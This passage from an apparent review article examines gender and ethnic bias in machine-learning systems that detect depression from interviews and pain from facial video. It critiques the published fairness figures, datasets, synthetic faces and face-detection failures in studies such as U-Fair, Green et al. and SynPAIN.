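The published figures for the interview datasets contradict each other. FairReFuse reportedly flagged women as depressed at 22.58 times the rate of men in DAIC-WOZ and 18.60 times in E-DAIC, which the researchers blame on small samples. But it also reportedly detected about 60% of depressed people in DAIC-WOZ, with a detection rate only 8% higher for women. To do that, it must have flagged at least 8% of all the men, so even if it had flagged every woman, the ratio could not have exceeded about 12. Another method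 in the comparison has a ratio of 0, which means it flagged no women, yet it is reported to have detected depressed women slightly more often than depressed men. These results can't show whether the referee reduced gender bias in interviews.

### Weighting the questionnaire items by gender

*U-Fair*, from 2025, starts from the possibility that women and men reach the same PHQ-8 total through different symptoms. Its network combines face, voice and words to predict each of the eight answers, adds them up and flags anyone who reaches 10. It learns a separate weight for each item and gender by minimising

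average over genders of the sum over items of [L / σ² + ln σ],

where L is the loss for that item and gender. The number σ represents how uncertain the answer is. Increasing σ makes mistakes on an item count less, while the term ln σ stops the algorithm from doing this without limit. For a fixed L, the sum is smallest when σ² = 2L, so the weight 1/σ² is 1/(2L). If the loss on the tiredness item is 0.25 for women and 0.5 for men, the weights are 2 and 1.

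The algorithm therefore gives less weight to whatever it predicts badly. This is the reverse of the worst-group loss that Junias and colleagues used on transcripts, which gives more weight to the group with the largest errors. Reducing the weight of noisy answers can make training more stable, but if the model does worse on men because it was trained on too few depressed men, its errors on men will count for less.

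In E-DAIC, the learned weight for tiredness was 0.91 for women and 0.60 for men, while the weight for trouble concentrating was 0.61 for women and 0.89 for men. The item on slowed movement or speech had one of the highest weights in both datasets. The researchers interpret the general ranking of the items as agreeing with a large European study of how well each one identifies depression. But an item is also easy to predict if nearly everyone answers "not at all". In E-DAIC, U-Fair was 93% accurate on slowed movement although it detected none of the people who reported it.

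The next table compares U-Fair with three simpler versions. The ratios divide the women's figure by the men's.

| Dataset and version | Detection rate | Share flagged | Equal opportunity | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ, single task | 50% | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| DAIC-WOZ, eight items, equal weights | 57% | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| DAIC-WOZ, weights by item | 43% | 1.23 | 1.70 | 1.31 |
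| DAIC-WOZ, U-Fair | 60% | 1.06 | 1.46 | 1.17 |
| E-DAIC, single task | 87% | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| E-DAIC, eight items, equal weights | 80% | 1.25 | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| E-DAIC, weights by item | 26% | 3.86 | 2.31 | 8.21 |
| E-DAIC, U-Fair | 45% | 1.67 | 1.00 | 5.00 |

U-Fair was fairer than the version with one weight per item on every measure in both datasets. Compared with equal weights, its results were mixed. In DAIC-WOZ, the equal opportunity ratio was 0.78 with equal weights, slightly favouring men, and 1.46 with U-Fair, more strongly favouring women. In E-DAIC, U-Fair brought the ratio to parity at 1.00, but the detection rate fell from 80% to 45% and equalised odds moved further from parity, from 1.41 to 5.00.

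The scores need rechecking before anyone relies on them. U-Fair's published accuracy in E-DAIC is 90%, with a detection rate of 45% and a precision of 46%. These can all be correct only if about 9% of the test participants were depressed, but Chiang and colleagues reported 17 of 56, or 30%. At 30%, the same detection rate and precision would give an accuracy of about 67%.

The results for individual items suggest a problem with the equal opportunity measure. For every item, the ratio of shares flagged is 0.96 times the equal opportunity ratio in DAIC-WOZ and 1.55 times in E-DAIC. True detection rates would not stay so exactly proportional to the shares flagged. The pattern would arise if the calculation compared the numbers of women and men flagged, because 0.96 is 23/24, the ratio of men to women in the DAIC-WOZ test set. The final yes-or-no results don't all follow this pattern, so it is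 unclear whether the same mistake affected them.

### Attempts from 2026

Cheong, Mogharabin and colleagues (2026), in *FairSSL*, call the evidence on combining modalities contradictory or inconclusive. They cite an earlier study of automated video interviews in which combining modalities slightly improved predictions but reduced fairness. Their method first trains a network to give segments of a person's face and voice recordings similar internal features. Three of its four versions also align the features of different people, and two of those match people with the same depression label. They aim to keep the information specific to each modality while making the features less dependent on gender.

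On D-Vlog, one version of *FairSSL* brought the ratio of shares flagged from 1.41 to 1.00. Its equal opportunity score was still 2.21, apparently for the same reason as in U-Fair's item results. In most rows of the D-Vlog comparison, that score is about 2.2 times the ratio of shares flagged, as it would be if the score compared counts of people instead of shares and the test set had 2.2 women's vlogs for each man's. The four versions of *FairSSL* were between 57% and 60% accurate, while calling every vlog depressed would be right for about 58% of the collection.

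Chiang and colleagues instructed the two vision-language models in writing to reason step by step, rely on clinical signs and ignore gender and race. Phi-3.5-Vision then detected 14 of the 17 depressed people in E-DAIC, up from 10, but it also falsely flagged 15 of the 39 healthy people, up from 4, and its gender gap in detection grew from 7 points to 10. Qwen2-VL had no gap before or after the instructions because it flagged almost everyone, 54 of the 56 people before and 55 after. When the researchers instead penalised their trained classifiers for relying on features linked to gender, the classifiers flagged nobody. This removed the gap and gave an accuracy of 70%, higher than the same classifiers had reached with face, voice and words combined.

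## Gender gaps in detecting pain from facial video

Much of the research on automated pain detection relies on the UNBC-McMaster Shoulder Pain Expression Archive, a collection of videos of people with shoulder pain. Lucey, Cohn and colleagues describe in *Painful Data* how a team at two Canadian universities recruited 63 men and 66 women. The researchers filmed each participant's face while the participant moved an arm as far as possible or a physiotherapist moved it. After each movement, participants marked their worst pain on a 10-centimetre line. Trained observers later rated the pain they saw in the videos from 0 to 5. The public version, released in 2011, has 200 videos (48,398 frames) of 25 people moving their own arms.

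Certified coders scored the facial movements in every frame, and the archive combines six of these action units into the PSPI score:

PSPI = AU4 + max(AU6, AU7) + max(AU9, AU10) + AU43.

AU4 is a lowered brow, AU6 raised cheeks, AU7 tightened eyelids, AU9 a wrinkled nose, AU10 a raised upper lip and AU43 closed eyes. Closed eyes score 0 or 1 and the other movements score from 0 to 5, so the maximum score is 16. A face with raised cheeks at 3, a wrinkled nose at 2 and closed eyes scores 3 + 2 + 1 = 6.

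Green and colleagues used this archive to test whether pain models work equally well for women and men. They counted any score above 0 as pain, which gave them 8,369 pain frames, about 17% of the total. Of these, 63% scored only 1 or 2, and closed eyes alone are enough for a 1. The models' task was therefore mostly to distinguish slight facial movements from none.

### Four models, one direction

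Two of the models were support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin. For each image, they received 6,084 numbers describing the direction of edges in small patches. The linear SVM draws a flat boundary, while the RBF version can draw a curved one. The other two were neural networks that other developers had already trained on a large collection of everyday photographs. One was a convolutional network, which builds a representation of an image from local patterns. The other was a vision transformer, which cuts the image into squares and relates them to one another.

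The rates below come from the counts of correct and incorrect predictions that Green and colleagues published for each gender. The test set had 553 pain frames of men and 1,131 of women. The convolutional network detected pain in 473 of the men's frames (85.5%) and 1,058 of the women's (93.5%).

| Model | Men's pain detected | Women's pain detected | False alarms, men | False alarms, women | Disparate impact, men to women |
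|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 83.0% | 90.6% | 3.0% | 3.9% | 0.51 |
| RBF SVM | 81.4% | 90.5% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 0.46 |
| Convolutional network | 85.5% | 93.5% | 1.7% | 3.4% | 0.47 |
| Vision transformer | 94.8% | 97.4% | 1.3% | 2.0% | 0.50 |

All four models missed men's pain more often than women's. The vision transformer had the smallest gap, at 2.7 percentage points, and Green and colleagues suggest that its architecture and earlier training may make it less likely to pick up bias. But the vision transformer also made the fewest mistakes, which leaves less room for a gap. It missed 5.2% of men's pain frames and 2.6% of women's, so it was still twice as likely to miss men's pain. The ratio for the other three models was also close to two.

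Every model also gave more false alarms for women. The models were therefore more likely to flag women than men, whether or not the frame counted as pain. Bailey and Plumbley's voice models seem to have had a similar tendency with depression.

That pattern could arise even if the model didn't use gender. If men's pain frames mostly had a PSPI score of 1 and women's more often scored 3 or 4, the men's would be harder to detect. Women also had more pain frames, and probably more of the borderline frames just before and after a grimace, which a model can easily misjudge. Comparing detection at the same PSPI score would test the first explanation, but Green's published results combine all scores above 0.

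### Why a disparate impact of 0.5 is no evidence of bias

Every model flagged pain in men about half as often as in women. But pain frames made up 11.5% of men's test frames (553 of 4,817) and 23.2% of women's (1,131 of 4,883), so a model that classified every frame correctly would have a disparate impact (the men's rate divided by the women's) of 0.50.

The linear SVM had the disparate impact closest to 1, at 0.51, partly because it wrongly flagged 130 of the men's frames as showing pain. It flagged 589 of the men's frames in total, though only 553 showed pain. Green and colleagues warn that the difference in pain frames between men and women makes disparate impact inconclusive here.

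A model can be almost equally accurate for men and women and still detect pain less often in one group. The RBF SVM had the smallest gap in accuracy, at 97.3% for men and 97.0% for women, but the largest gap in detection, at 9 points.

### The same faces in training and test

Green and colleagues split each participant's frames into 60% for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing, so that every set would contain pain and no-pain frames from everyone. As a result, everyone in the test set also appeared in the training set.

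If the researchers assigned frames at random, 84% of the test frames had at least one adjacent, nearly identical frame in the training set (1 − 0.4²). A model could do well by matching a test frame to a near copy from training, without being able to recognise pain on a new face.

Lucey and colleagues had avoided mixing people between training and test data in their baseline test. They trained a linear SVM on 24 people, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each person. With the same rule for what counts as pain, their best version had an AUC of 0.839, compared with 0.923 for Green's linear SVM and 0.997 for the vision transformer. The models used different features, so the mixing of people may not explain the whole difference, but Yeh and colleagues' voice models showed that its effect can be large.

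The mixing also makes the gender gap harder to interpret. Judging by their share of the test frames, the men had about 1,650 pain frames in the training set and the women about 3,370, so a man's test frame had fewer near copies to match. That alone could have made the models miss more of the men's pain, even if men's expressions were just as easy to read. With new patients, the gap might be larger or smaller, or favour men, and only a test on people who don't appear in the training set can settle that.

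### Artificial pain frames

Pain frames were rare in the training set, so Green and colleagues increased them from 5,012 to 24,007 to match the number of no-pain frames. They made most of the new frames with SMOTE, which blends similar real examples. They applied it to each participant separately to avoid mixing two people's faces.

About two-thirds of the original pain frames showed women, so about two-thirds of the new ones did too. The training set had been almost balanced, with 14,413 frames of men and 14,606 of women. After the new frames were added, it had 20,630 of men and 27,384 of women. Green and colleagues acknowledge that this introduced a gender bias.

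Oversampling also gave the models a new way to improve their accuracy, by using gender, which is easy to see in a face. This is probably a bigger problem than the number of frames. Oversampling raised the share of training frames labelled as pain from about 11% to about 38% for men and from about 23% to about 59% for women. Labelling every woman as in pain and every man as free of pain would have been correct for 60% of the new training set, compared with 50% for giving every frame the same label. In the original set, gender alone could not improve on labelling every frame "no pain".

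The models had higher rates of both detection and false alarms for women, possibly because the share of training frames showing pain differed between men and women. The researchers could test this by adding artificial frames until half of the men's frames and half of the women's showed pain, and then retraining the models. If the gender gaps disappeared, the imbalance would be the likely cause.

Blending also left visible traces. In a published example, it distorted the frame number printed in the corner of the video. Nearly four-fifths of the pain images in training were artificial and none of the no-pain images were, so a model could partly learn to recognise blending instead of pain. The test set contained only real frames, so a model that relied on signs of blending would miss pain there.

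### Twelve men and thirteen women

Two researchers labeled the participants' gender from the images and checked each other's decisions. The labels are based on how participants appeared, which may differ from how participants would describe themselves. One wrong label would move about 4% of all frames from one group to the other.

Even with perfect labels, 12 men cannot represent men in general. The average man contributed 46 pain frames to the test set. If the convolutional network had detected 44 more of the men's pain frames, its detection rate for men would have equalled its rate for women. A single man whose pain the network never detected could therefore account for almost the whole gap.

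The uncertainty of the 8-point gap depends on how much detection rates vary between people, not on the number of frames. If rates typically varied by 15 points from one person to the next, the 95% confidence interval with 12 men and 13 women would run from about 20 points in the women's favour to 4 points in the men's. The published counts give only totals for men and for women, so readers can't work out the actual variation.

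### Pain shown and pain felt

PSPI scores can differ sharply from people's own ratings of their pain. Lucey and colleagues describe one participant whose strongest expression scored 6 but who rated the pain 9 out of 10, and another whose strongest expression scored 14 but who rated the pain 7.

Trained observers often saw no pain in videos where participants reported it. Participants reported no pain in 35 of the 200 public videos, but observers saw none in 92, so observers missed reported pain in at least 57. That is more than a third of the 165 videos in which participants reported pain, although many of their ratings were low.

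In *Faces of clinical pain* (2021), Kunz, Prkachin and colleagues studied 126 people from the full archive while a physiotherapist moved their painful arm. All reported some pain during the tests and rated it just under 3 out of 10 on average. About 10% showed no facial response. Among the rest, the most common pattern was narrowed eyes alone. Others combined narrowed eyes with an open mouth, a wrinkled nose, or lowered brows and closed eyes. PSPI gives no points for an open mouth, so it underrates people who express pain that way compared with those who wrinkle their nose.

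Neither the four patterns nor the lack of expression was significantly more common in one gender. This is some evidence against the idea that men's pain looks different from women's. The comparison could not show whether women grimace more strongly, because Kunz and colleagues had adjusted the scores to remove differences in overall expressiveness before sorting people into patterns. With only 12 to 14 unexpressive people in each round of tests, they could also have missed a moderate gender difference in how often people show no expression.

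A larger dataset did show a difference in how strongly men and women express pain. In *Sex differences in facial expressions of pain*, Schneider, Lautenbacher and Kunz (2024) combined seven of their group's studies, with 192 men and 200 women. The researchers heated a small area of skin, usually to 3°C above the temperature at which that person began to feel pain. Women and men rated the pain equally, but the women's faces showed more of it, by 0.40 standard deviations. The difference appeared at the brow and mouth and around the eyes, nose and upper lip. Earlier, smaller studies had conflicted, and the two with chronic pain patients had found opposite results.

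A difference of 0.40 standard deviations leaves a lot of overlap between women and men. If expressiveness follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman would show more pain than a randomly chosen man 61% of the time. The difference can still matter, because a system with a single cutoff that detected 70% of women in pain would detect only about 55% of men in equal pain.

PSPI labels would hide that gap by classing the other 45% of men and 30% of women as pain-free. Green's gap is therefore a difference in how well the models detect visible expressions. The gap in detecting felt pain could be larger if the men in the archive showed no pain on their faces more often than the women did.

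The women in the archive had twice the men's share of pain frames, which could mean that they showed pain more readily or that their shoulders hurt more. The archive includes self-ratings of pain for every video, so researchers could compare women and men who reported the same level of pain. They could also use the ratings to check how many painful movements each model missed altogether.

### A test on artificial faces

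In *SynPAIN* (2025), Taati, Muzammil and colleagues tried to address the shortage of participants by using a commercial image generator to create 5,355 artificial adults. Each has a neutral face and a second face that shows either pain or something else, such as talking or laughing. The set has similar numbers of women and men, and of pain and non-pain expressions.

Taati and colleagues used the artificial faces to test an existing model that compares a person's expression with their neutral face. Its developers trained it on the shoulder pain archive and on videos of older adults from the University of Regina, where 74 of the 95 people with pain labels were women. In an earlier test on real faces, its scores correlated with the pain labels almost equally well for men (0.46) and women (0.50). On the artificial faces, its AUC was 0.670 for men and 0.749 for women. Taati and colleagues suggest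 that the earlier test was too small to reveal the gap.

The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because there were more than 2,600 artificial people of each gender. The image generator is a more plausible cause. The "pain" label means only that the researchers asked the generator for a pained face. If it draws pain less clearly on men's faces, perhaps because it learned from stereotyped pictures, even a fair model would do worse on the men.

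A second experiment counts against that explanation. Taati and colleagues trained the same kind of model from scratch on artificial faces of both genders, and its AUC on new artificial faces was 0.723 for men and 0.728 for women. The men's pictures therefore contained enough information for a model to recognise pain about as well as it did in the women's. This makes the existing model's training data a more likely source of the gap, although a model trained on artificial faces can also learn quirks that real faces lack.

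The shortage of men in that data may be only part of the problem. If it were the whole problem, training on men should have helped most. But a model trained only on artificial men had an AUC of 0.574 on other artificial men, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. A model trained only on women scored 0.750 on men, better than the model trained on both. Taati and colleagues infer that the women's expressions in their dataset contain features of pain that generalise better. It is unknown whether this is true of real women or only of this generator's images.

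They also found a gender gap in face detection, the step before pain is assessed. FaceReader, a commercial program that measures action units, failed to find a face in 6.6% of the men's pictures and 2.0% of the women's. Beards, which the researchers requested for some of the men, may partly explain the gap. The program failed on 12.4% of the pained faces but only 1.2% of the neutral ones. A monitoring system built on such software could miss some of men's pain by failing to detect their faces, and a fairness test that skipped the failed images would not count those misses.

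Adding artificial older faces to the real training data raised average precision, a measure of how reliable a model's flags are across thresholds, from 0.345 to 0.369 on the Regina videos. The published results are split by dementia status but not by gender, so they don't show whether the extra faces narrowed the gender gap.

### Signals from the body

People can control their facial expressions more easily than their sweating, so models that use signals from the skin might avoid a gender gap caused by differences in expression. But men's and women's bodies can also respond differently to pain. In a preliminary study, *Female–male Differences Should be Considered in Physical Pain Quantification*, Kong, Posada-Quintero and Chon (2021) argue that sex matters when estimating pain from electrodermal activity, the changes in the skin's electrical properties caused by sweating.

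*Children's Pain Identification Based on Skin Potential Signal* (2023) reports no significant effect of sex when detecting pain from a related signal, the voltage on the skin. The model was right for 72.6% of 73 samples from girls and 70.1% of 87 samples from boys. Even if every sample came from a different child, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 12 points in the boys' favour to 17 in the girls'. The true gap could therefore be larger than the one in Green's convolutional network.

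Several existing datasets would allow a better comparison. *Survey on Pain Detection Using Machine Learning Models* (Fang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) lists three that use the strength of a painful stimulus as the label: BioVid, with 87 healthy adults, SenseEmotion, with 45, and X-ITE, with 134. All three contain video of the face and measurements of sweating, heartbeat and muscle activity, and the last two also include sound. With these labels, a man who feels pain but doesn't show it counts as a missed case. Researchers could also test whether a gender gap in detecting pain from the face appears when pain is detected from the same people's voices or sweating.

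In the three datasets, researchers adjusted the stimulus to each person. In the experiments that Schneider and colleagues combined, women began to feel pain at lower temperatures, so they received an average of 48.4°C and men 49.2°C for the same reported pain. If researchers had labelled the recordings by temperature alone, a model could have seemed better at detecting women's pain only because women felt more pain than men at the same temperature.

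## Ethnicity and skin colour in detecting pain from faces

Most of the people in the shoulder pain archive are White, so it is of little use for comparing pain detection across ethnic groups. Fabi, Xu and de Sa (2022), in *Exploring the Racial Bias in Pain Detection with a Computer Vision Model*, used generated faces instead, hoping to explain why people see pain less readily on Black faces. They knew which faces their model had learned from, whereas it is hard to find out which faces a person has grown up seeing.

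The model estimates nine action units. Its network was trained first to recognise 2,622 celebrities, most of them White, and then on the shoulder pain archive. Fabi and colleagues created 25 male faces with FaceGen Modeller, a program with a separate setting for each muscle movement. They made four versions of each face: lighter skin, darker skin, European features and colouring, and African features and colouring. All four had the same expression settings, so any difference between them in the model's estimates had to come from the colour or shape of the face.

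The sum of the nine estimates did not differ significantly between lighter and darker skin or between European and African faces. Individual movements did differ, in both directions:

| Action unit | Higher estimate by skin shade | Higher estimate by race |
|---|---|---|
| AU4, lowered brow | no clear difference | European |
| AU6, raised cheeks | darker | African |
| AU7, tightened eyelids | no clear difference | European |
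| AU10, raised upper lip | darker | African |
| AU12, raised lip corners | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| AU20, stretched lips | no clear difference | European |
| AU25, parted lips | lighter | European |
| AU26, dropped jaw | lighter | African |
| AU43, closed eyes | lighter | no clear difference |

Some of these differences could cancel out in a pain score. PSPI counts only the larger of AU6 and AU7, which both narrow the eyes. When the researchers gradually gave one African face European features around the eyes, the estimate for AU7 rose and the estimate for AU6 fell. They suggest that the model detects the narrowing equally well on both faces but assigns it to different action units. A lower estimate for the brow would still reduce an African face's score, and a higher one for the upper lip would raise it. The model also estimates PSPI directly, but Fabi and colleagues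 did not publish those estimates by race.

### Higher estimates and better detection

Higher estimates are not always more accurate. On one European face with fully parted lips, the model estimated the parting at 97% of its maximum, compared with 40% on the African version. With the skin colours swapped, the estimates were 32% for the European features and 103% for the African ones. Fabi and colleagues think the contrast between skin, lips and teeth may be responsible.

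When the setting for parted lips was zero, the model's estimate for parted lips was already 74% on the European face and 28% on the African face, so most of the gap was there before the movement began. With a cutoff of 50%, the model would have reported parted lips on the European face at every setting and on the African face at none. Comparing each person with their own neutral face would remove a constant difference of this kind, but not all of the gap here, because the estimate rose by 23 points on the European face and only 12 on the African one.

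Exposure to White faces can't explain the results by itself, because it should have made the model more accurate on European faces for every movement, and it did not. It may still have contributed. A model trained on few dark-skinned faces could mistake light reflected from a cheek for a raised cheek, and so overestimate that movement. Fabi and colleagues tested one network with one training history. Training the same network on several mixtures of faces would show whether the differences shrink as the share of Black faces rises.

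Some of the same researchers tested the pain model again in 2022, along with two public emotion models. In *Exploring Biases in Facial Expression Analysis using Synthetic Faces*, Raina, Monares and colleagues lightened synthetic African faces and darkened European ones without changing their shape, and activated one facial movement at a time. Colour alone made a significant difference in nine of 18 comparisons, but the models did not do consistently worse on either colour. On both face shapes, lighter skin raised the estimate for eyelid tightening and darker skin raised the estimate for upper lip movement.

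The 224 images include only one picture for each version, movement and strength, so each test compared at most six pairs of images. The very small p-values, one of them about two in a billion, show that colour affected the estimates for those pictures, but they give little indication of how often it would do so for other faces. One of the emotion models, Intel's OpenVINO, also detected more anger in expressionless African faces with dark skin than in the lightened versions, but showed no such difference for European faces.

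### Human ratings of the same expressions

People's judgements of facial movements also change with skin tone. In *From Deception to Perception*, Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025) edited 100 photographs of Black and White people in pain so that each person appeared with both skin tones and at two ages, then converted the pictures to greyscale. Online raters, 2,000 on an American platform and 1,200 in China, each scored the action units in one image, and the researchers calculated PSPI from these scores.

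On the American platform, the White versions scored 11.9 out of 16 and the Black versions 10.8. In China, the scores were 10.6 and 9.6. Scoring muscle movements instead of pain therefore doesn't make labels independent of skin tone, at least when the coders are online raters who have passed a short screening test.

Raters in both countries gave the White versions higher scores for a lowered brow, tightened eyelids and a wrinkled nose, and the Black versions higher scores for a raised upper lip. Raised cheeks also scored higher on the Black versions, though the difference was significant only in China. The pain model in Raina's test measures four of these five movements, and darkening or lightening the African faces shifted its estimates for all four in the same direction as the raters' scores. The model was trained on an archive with few Black patients, so it had little chance to learn a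 racial double standard from the coders. This agreement suggests that some of the raters' bias may come from how skin tone changes the look of creases and shadows, not only from beliefs about who feels pain.

The editing itself could have contributed. Liu and colleagues checked that it did not move the main points of the face, but it could have softened wrinkles without moving those points.

They also trained a neural network on the ratings and measured how much its predictions differed between the two skin-tone versions of the same face. They published the difference as a percentage:

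| Training labels | Image only | Image plus race, gender and age |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings as given | 1.3% | 13.4% |
| Average of the Black and White versions | 1.0% | 3.1% |

Averaging changed only the labels, so the fall from 13.4% to 3.1% is fairly direct evidence that raters' bias can enter a pain model. The network seems to have picked up much less of that bias from the images alone. Each test set showed only about ten people, so the change from 1.3% to 1.0% could easily be chance. Adding race, gender and age also cut the typical error against a doctor's ratings from 3.6 points to 2.8, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the bias.

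### When the software can't find the face

Recordings of real people also show no consistent advantage for White faces in reading action units, but they do show a large gap in an earlier step. *Female, white, 27?* (Pahl, Rieger and colleagues, 2022) examined ten sets of recordings with 526 people. White people appeared in 62% of the frames, Asian people in 16%, and African American and Hispanic people in 11% each. Four coders judged ethnicity from appearance for most of the recordings.

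The researchers tested OpenFace and a newer program, NISL2020, each on recordings it had not been trained on. The table gives F1 averaged over several action units. The test recordings and the sets of action units differed between the two programs, so scores should be compared only within a column.

| Group | OpenFace | NISL2020, when it found a face | NISL2020, all frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
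| Asian | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| White | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Hispanic | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

OpenFace scored highest on African Americans, while NISL2020 scored lowest on them, although the gap was small when it had detected the face. These differences are weak evidence about error rates, because F1 also depends on how often each group made the facial movements. OpenFace's test also included only seven Asian and seven Hispanic people.

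The last column shows NISL2020's results when it first had to find the face. Its face detector, MTCNN, found the face in 48.8% of frames of African Americans and 95.1% of frames of everyone else. Pahl and colleagues counted a missed face as a wrong answer for every action unit. That is somewhat harsh, because a program that finds no face raises no false alarms, but it would still miss any action units that were present. If a pain model detected 70% of pained expressions in the faces it found, then at these rates it would detect about 34% of all pained expressions in African Americans and 67% in others.

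Most of the missed faces came from one set of recordings with soft lighting and a dark blue background. In those recordings, MTCNN found the faces of African American women in 20% of frames and African American men in 7%, compared with more than 98% for the other groups. In a brighter set, it found the faces of African Americans in 86% of frames and White people in 94%. Better lighting would close much of the gap, but a camera beside a hospital bed also has to work at night. The researchers tried increasing the contrast with software, but this did not recover enough faces.

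Raina and colleagues had the same problem with MTCNN, which sometimes missed the dark-skinned generated faces or marked the wrong area. They solved it by cropping each dark-skinned face at the position of its light-skinned counterpart. This fix wouldn't work in a clinic, because real patients have no such counterpart.

FaceReader, another program, showed a similar gap on the artificial faces in SynPAIN. Taati and colleagues report that it found no face in 11.4% of the pictures of Black people, compared with 6.0% for South Asian, 2.2% for Middle Eastern, 1.0% for White and 0.8% for East Asian people. When the faces showed pain, it missed 29.9% of Black faces and 3.6% of White faces. Across all expressions, it missed 18.8% of Black men's faces, the highest rate of any group, and 4.8% of Black women's.

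### Pain detection on artificial patients

Taati and colleagues created the faces in SynPAIN by sending written descriptions to the image generator Ideogram 2.0. The descriptions varied clothing, weight and facial hair, and usually indicated ethnicity by nationality, such as "Dutch" or "Nigerian". Some simply described the person as being in pain, while others listed movements such as a lowered brow. The researchers removed pictures with obvious faults. Each of the five ethnic groups has between 1,032 and 1,179 people, aged either 20 to 35 or 75 to 93.

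The table gives the AUC by ethnicity and age for the existing pain model, trained on real faces, and for the one trained on artificial faces.

| Test faces | Existing model | Trained on artificial faces |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.697 | 0.714 |
| White | 0.690 | 0.727 |
| Middle Eastern | 0.721 | 0.732 |
| South Asian | 0.667 | 0.757 |
| East Asian | 0.708 | 0.681 |
| Aged 20 to 35 | 0.729 | 0.755 |
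| Aged 75 to 93 | 0.663 | 0.692 |

The existing model did almost equally well on Black and White faces. Its largest ethnic gap was 0.054, between Middle Eastern and South Asian faces, and this may be partly chance because it is the largest of ten possible comparisons. The gap between women and men was larger, at 0.079. The age gap is also too large to put down to chance with so many faces, and it appeared in both models. Age was also the strongest source of bias in Pahl's study of real faces. NISL2020's F1 was 0.60 for people aged 25 to 34 and 0.30 for those aged 45 to 54.

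The existing model did particularly badly on older East Asian faces, with an AUC of 0.623, compared with 0.779 for younger ones. Taati and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of older East Asian people in its training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model trained on similar numbers from each group also did worst on East Asian faces. Something about the pictures probably also made pain harder to recognise.

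Training on a person's own group did not reliably help either. A model trained only on Black faces had an AUC of 0.631 on other Black faces, while models trained only on White or South Asian faces scored 0.718 and 0.731 on Black faces. A model trained only on East Asian faces scored 0.572 on other East Asian faces. Like Fabi's results, these give little support to a simple exposure account, but they could also come from how the generator depicts each group.

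### Stereotypes in the image generator

FaceGen users set the strength of each muscle movement, but Ideogram users don't have that control when they generate a "Nigerian" or a "Dutch" person in pain. If Ideogram's training pictures showed Black people screaming and White people wincing, it might draw Black people's pain more strongly. An ordinary pain detection model would then detect their pain more easily, and the test could miss a bias against real Black patients. If Ideogram drew their pain more weakly, the test could show a bias that doesn't exist.

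Nobody has shown that Ideogram does this, but it does generate less varied faces for some groups than for others. Taati and colleagues used a face-recognition program to compare the generated faces within each group. Among East Asian women, 5.7% of pairs were highly similar, compared with 2.0% of pairs of White women and 0.3% of pairs of White men. The descriptions named only nine East Asian nationalities but 43 for White people, which may explain part of the ethnic difference. It doesn't explain why women looked more alike than men in every ethnic group. The face-recognition program may be worse at telling people apart in some groups, so these figures could exaggerate the lack of variety.

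Two people who checked the pictures identified the intended expression 96% and 94% of the time. They could therefore tell pain from talking or laughing, but this doesn't show that the pain was equally strong in every group. Certified coders could check this by scoring the action units without knowing the descriptions, but Taati and colleagues leave evaluation by experts to future work. It would also help to compare faces generated from the words "in pain" with faces generated from a list of movements, since the generator could rely more on stereotypes when the movements aren't specified.

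The artificial faces helped only a little with real patients. Adding 2,895 artificial older faces to about 226,000 real training images barely changed the AUC on the Regina videos, from 0.775 to 0.778 (p = 0.081). The gain in average precision was statistically significant (p = 0.024). For people with dementia, who most need such a system, average precision rose from 0.396 to 0.419, but the AUC fell from 0.787 to 0.778. Taati and colleagues give no results by ethnicity for the real patients.

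### How little is known about real patients

It is very hard to find studies, even from 2025 and 2026, that report how well a face-based pain detector works for real patients in each ethnic group. Green and colleagues compared only women and men, and called for the same analysis on other pain datasets. *A Public Health Approach to Automated Pain Intensity Recognition*, a 2025 study of chest pain, reports high performance but acknowledges that its training data do not cover the full range of ages, genders and ethnicities.

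The older datasets are of little use for studying ethnic bias. Ordun, Cha and colleagues note in *Intelligent Sight and Sound* that at least 17 of the 129 people in the full shoulder pain archive were not White, and the much smaller public version may include fewer. EmoPain, a set of recordings of chronic back pain, has 18 White participants out of 22. BioVid's creators published no information on race or ethnicity.

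Ordun and colleagues helped to start a more balanced collection of videos at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Cancer patients film themselves at home for three months, describing how they feel and answering questions about their pain. The researchers plan to recruit 112 people, seven for each combination of sex, lighter or darker skin, and four levels of pain. Patients classify their own skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists devised to estimate how skin reacts to sunlight. Each video's pain label is the patient's own rating of their worst pain in the month before joining, which avoids an observer's bias. But the label is the same for all of a patient's videos, so a video filmed when the patient has no pain can still be labelled as showing pain.

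The baseline results cover 29 patients who joined between December 2020 and July 2021. Eight of the 12 patients with darker skin reported pain, compared with eight of the 17 with lighter skin. Only three patients were women with darker skin, and all three were in the severe-pain group. A model could therefore use skin colour as a clue to pain, and several of the models received sex and skin type as inputs.

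The model that used only faces had an average accuracy of 56.8% across patients, while labelling everyone as in pain would have been right for 55%. The best model reached 65.7%, but it also used the patients' answers about how pain affected their mood and daily life. A model that used those answers with sex, skin type and time of day, but no video, reached 65.0%. Ordun and colleagues don't report accuracy by skin type. Their face detector, MTCNN, found no usable face in about 9% of the frames, and they don't say whether it failed more often on darker skin.

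At the reported rate of two new patients a month, the study would have reached 112 people around the end of 2024. The full set would have 42 people in pain in each skin group, which gives a good chance of finding a gap of about 30 percentage points in detection rates, but could easily miss a gap of 10 points.

Developers have sometimes claimed their systems were fair before anyone had tested this. In 2023, Timothy Heintz, the lead author of a study on detecting surgical patients' pain by camera, told Medical Xpress that the system could provide "unbiased" results, unlike assessments by staff. He later co-wrote *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales* (Cu, Dundas and colleagues, 2025), which shows how difficult it is to check such a claim by skin colour. In that study, three annotators rated the skin tone of 90 patients from a trial of camera-based pain monitors. About 10% of the patients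 were Black.

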